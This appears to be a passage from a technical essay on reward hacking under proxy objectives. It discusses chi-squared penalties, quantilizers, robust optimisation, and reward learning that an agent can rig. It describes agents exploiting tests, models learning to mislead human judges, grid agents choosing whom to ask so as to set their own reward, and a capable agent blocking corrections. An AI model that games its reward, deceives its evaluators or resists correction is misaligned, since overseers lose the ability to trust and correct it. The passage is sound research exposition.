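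$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{P(\pi)-P(\pi_0)}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\right],$$

where σ_V and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy.

To prove this, let v and p be the two rewards, standardized to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of p that v doesn't account for is p − rv, which has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of this part can change by at most √((1 − r²)χ²) between the base policy and the new one. So if P rises by more than that, some of the rise must come from V.

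For an agent that always does careful work, χ² is 4 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.42 over the programmers. The true gain is 0.48. For an agent that always uses the exploit, χ² is 999 and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.32, which is almost exactly the true loss. KL divergence differs much less between the two agents (1.6 and 6.9) because it grows only with the logarithm of how unusual the behaviour is.

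Comparing visit frequencies, rather than only the choices in each state, also matters when small changes add up. In an insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes almost the same choices as the base policy in each state. Over time, though, it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range, so its visit frequencies differ noticeably from the base policy's. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

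*Correlated Proxies* tested these penalties in five tasks. The first three come from Pan and colleagues, though here V in the insulin task is the patient's health and P is mainly the cost of insulin. In the chatbot task, V is a larger reward model. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes, and P also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered. The table gives V in each case, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

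| Task | Base policy | P, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The chi-squared penalty prevented the collapse in every case and improved on the base policy. In traffic and insulin, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on V, but only 11% in the COVID-19 task, where the best policies are presumably far from the base policy. These figures use the best penalty size in each case, which the researchers could identify only because they knew V. They did not train the chatbot on its V because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit that V too.

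### Preparing for the worst correlated objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, combine this assumption with worst-case planning. Their agent maximises its value under the least favourable V that has a correlation of r with P. On the standard scale, every such V is r times p plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with p, and the worst choice for that something is whatever falls most as the agent departs from the base policy. This gives the objective

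$$r\,p(\pi) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p(\pi)^2}.$$

Subtracting p(π)² removes the part of the departure that P explains, so the agent incurs no penalty for it. In the programming example, the guaranteed gain from careful work rises from 0.42 to 0.47.

Across the same five tasks, their agents had better worst-case values than agents trained with the earlier penalty and were competitive on the actual V. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because their agents were trained to maximise worst-case value. That measure also excludes runs that entered situations the base policy never visited, where the worst case has no lower limit, though they reported how often such visits happened.

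They also found a practical fault in the earlier method. Agents trained with it still went to places the base policy never visited, although in theory they should not. The penalty relies on a network that estimates how unusual each situation is, and that network was undertrained. Training it longer substantially reduced these visits.

Nobody has a principled way to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A low r makes the agent too cautious. Assuming that V is a weighted sum of known features can reduce this problem, but the advantage shrank when V included features the designer had left out, and such omissions are the usual reason for worrying about P.

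### What restraint costs if P was right

If the exploit really is worth 1.0, the value P assigns it, then V equals P and the best agent maximises P. In that case, all of these limits reduce the value the agent achieves.

| Agent | V if the exploit is worthless | V if P is right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the programmers | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Maximises P | 0 | 1.00 |
| Maximises V̄, with q = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
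| Quantilizer, f = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, f = 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Chi-squared penalty, r = 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The restrained agents lose about 0.2 if P is right and avoid losing between 0.6 and 0.8 if it is wrong. This tradeoff is worthwhile here because the programmers already do careful work one time in five. If they did it one time in a million, a quantilizer would need f to be about one in a million to do careful work reliably, but the exploit would displace careful work at much larger values of f.

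Staying close to a base policy sacrifices the most value when the best policy is one that no person would think of. A quantilizer never takes an action that the base distribution rules out, and the chi-squared bound doesn't guarantee any improvement from reaching states that the base policy never visits. *Correlated Proxies* even constructs cases in which some policy improves both P and V while staying within the states the base policy visits, yet the bound cannot rise above zero for any policy. The agent can still do at least as well as the base policy by copying it.

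### Correcting the objective as training goes on

A designer can also keep revising P. People label samples of the agent's latest behaviour, the developers update the reward model, and training continues. The appeal, as *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) describes it, is that people can correct a faulty reward as the agent discovers ways to exploit it.

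Fresh labels help because they cover what the agent now does. Suppose a chatbot's reward model overrates one kind of answer that makes up 1 in 10,000 of its training examples. A designer who labels a few hundred more examples from the same distribution will probably never see that kind of answer. After a round of optimisation, the chatbot gives little else, so labelling a handful of its new answers reveals the error. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests repeated retraining and supports this, though only for small reward models and without human labels.

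The new labels don't cover the behaviour the agent will move to next. A penalty for moving too far in each round keeps the agent near behaviour that people have recently checked, so revising P and limiting optimisation work better together than either does alone. Over many rounds, the agent can still end up far from where it began, which would not be possible if the penalty were measured from a fixed base policy.

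### When the agent can influence what it learns

Labels can stop being evidence about V if the agent can control them. Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn their reward while maximising it. In one example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue, and that parent's answer determines the child's reward. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, but becoming a doctor is worth only 1 under the doctor reward, which is harder to earn. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother. It learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen its own reward.

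A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward it ends up with, averaged over what might happen. A riggable process can make an agent do things that are bad by every reward it is considering. For example, if asking the mother loses the child one point under both rewards, the child still asks her and gets 9, because asking the father would leave it with a reward worth only 1.

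A stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's observations reveal but don't change. The average V̄(h) has this property if the agent's model of its evidence is fixed in advance, because the agent can then change what it knows about V but not V itself. A process can meet the weaker requirement without meeting this one if the agent cannot shift the average but can still affect which reward it ends up with. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to be rewarded for winning with that colour. If the agent can swap the two rewards before the toss, each remains equally likely, but the agent will swap them so that it is rewarded for losing, which is easier than winning.

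Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a grid of twelve squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each turn carried a penalty of 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct reward and compared ordinary agents with agents that used a version of the reward-learning process that the agent could not influence.

| Answers | Ordinary agent | True value | Uninfluenceable agent's value |
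|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother first, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor". But as long as it doesn't ask, its reward remains an even mixture of the two, so the banker option gives it 5 points, half of 10, while the doctor option gives it only 1.

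Their remedy is to define the reward by what people would have said if the agent had not interfered. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone describes in a note an hour from now, and puts in an envelope, can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging the note. The agent then has to estimate something that never happened, and the designer has to define "the person" and "would have written" well enough for a strong agent to follow.

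The grid experiments illustrate the definitions but are weak evidence about how large systems behave. The pathologies also require an agent that plans around its own learning process. In ordinary training by rounds, the agent maximises the current reward model and is not rewarded for influencing the next one. Even so, Wen and colleagues' models became better at misleading human judges without such planning, because training reinforced whatever won approval.

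### Is finding and fixing faults enough?

The strongest argument for relying on corrections is that optimisation reveals which failures the designer needs to fix. An agent that maximises P settles on whichever exploit scores best, so the designer has to judge only that one. After the correction, the agent moves to the next. The designer therefore doesn't need to list every possible failure in advance, which answers Marklund and colleagues' objection that there are too many to list. This approach takes far less information than specifying V for every outcome, and it has worked in practice: when OpenAI's grader began to penalise tampering with tests, its model did not learn to tamper. Corrections also do little harm if P was right, since the designer finds nothing wrong and leaves the agent free to do its best.

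The argument assumes that people recognise an exploit when they see one. Suppose reviewers can spot 90% of the exploits available to an agent, and they correct each one they find until they find no more. Any exploits the agent still uses are among the 10% they cannot spot, so the review ends with a clean record even if the agent still has faults. A stronger agent has more exploits available that reviewers cannot spot.

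It also assumes that the first occurrence is survivable. A designer can correct a chatbot that flatters people, but if an agent loosens an energy grid's safety thresholds, the correction may come after the blackout. The designer also has to remain able to make corrections, and a capable agent that anticipates them may have reason to prevent them. Armstrong and colleagues see a conflict that better engineering may not remove. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", but one that no agent can influence requires the designer to settle a great deal in advance.

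Finding and fixing problems is therefore a reasonable plan for an agent whose mistakes are visible and reversible, such as a coding assistant whose work somebody reviews before using it. If a single unseen mistake could do lasting damage, the designer has to build in caution before the agent acts and accept that it will pass over some policies that would have turned out well.
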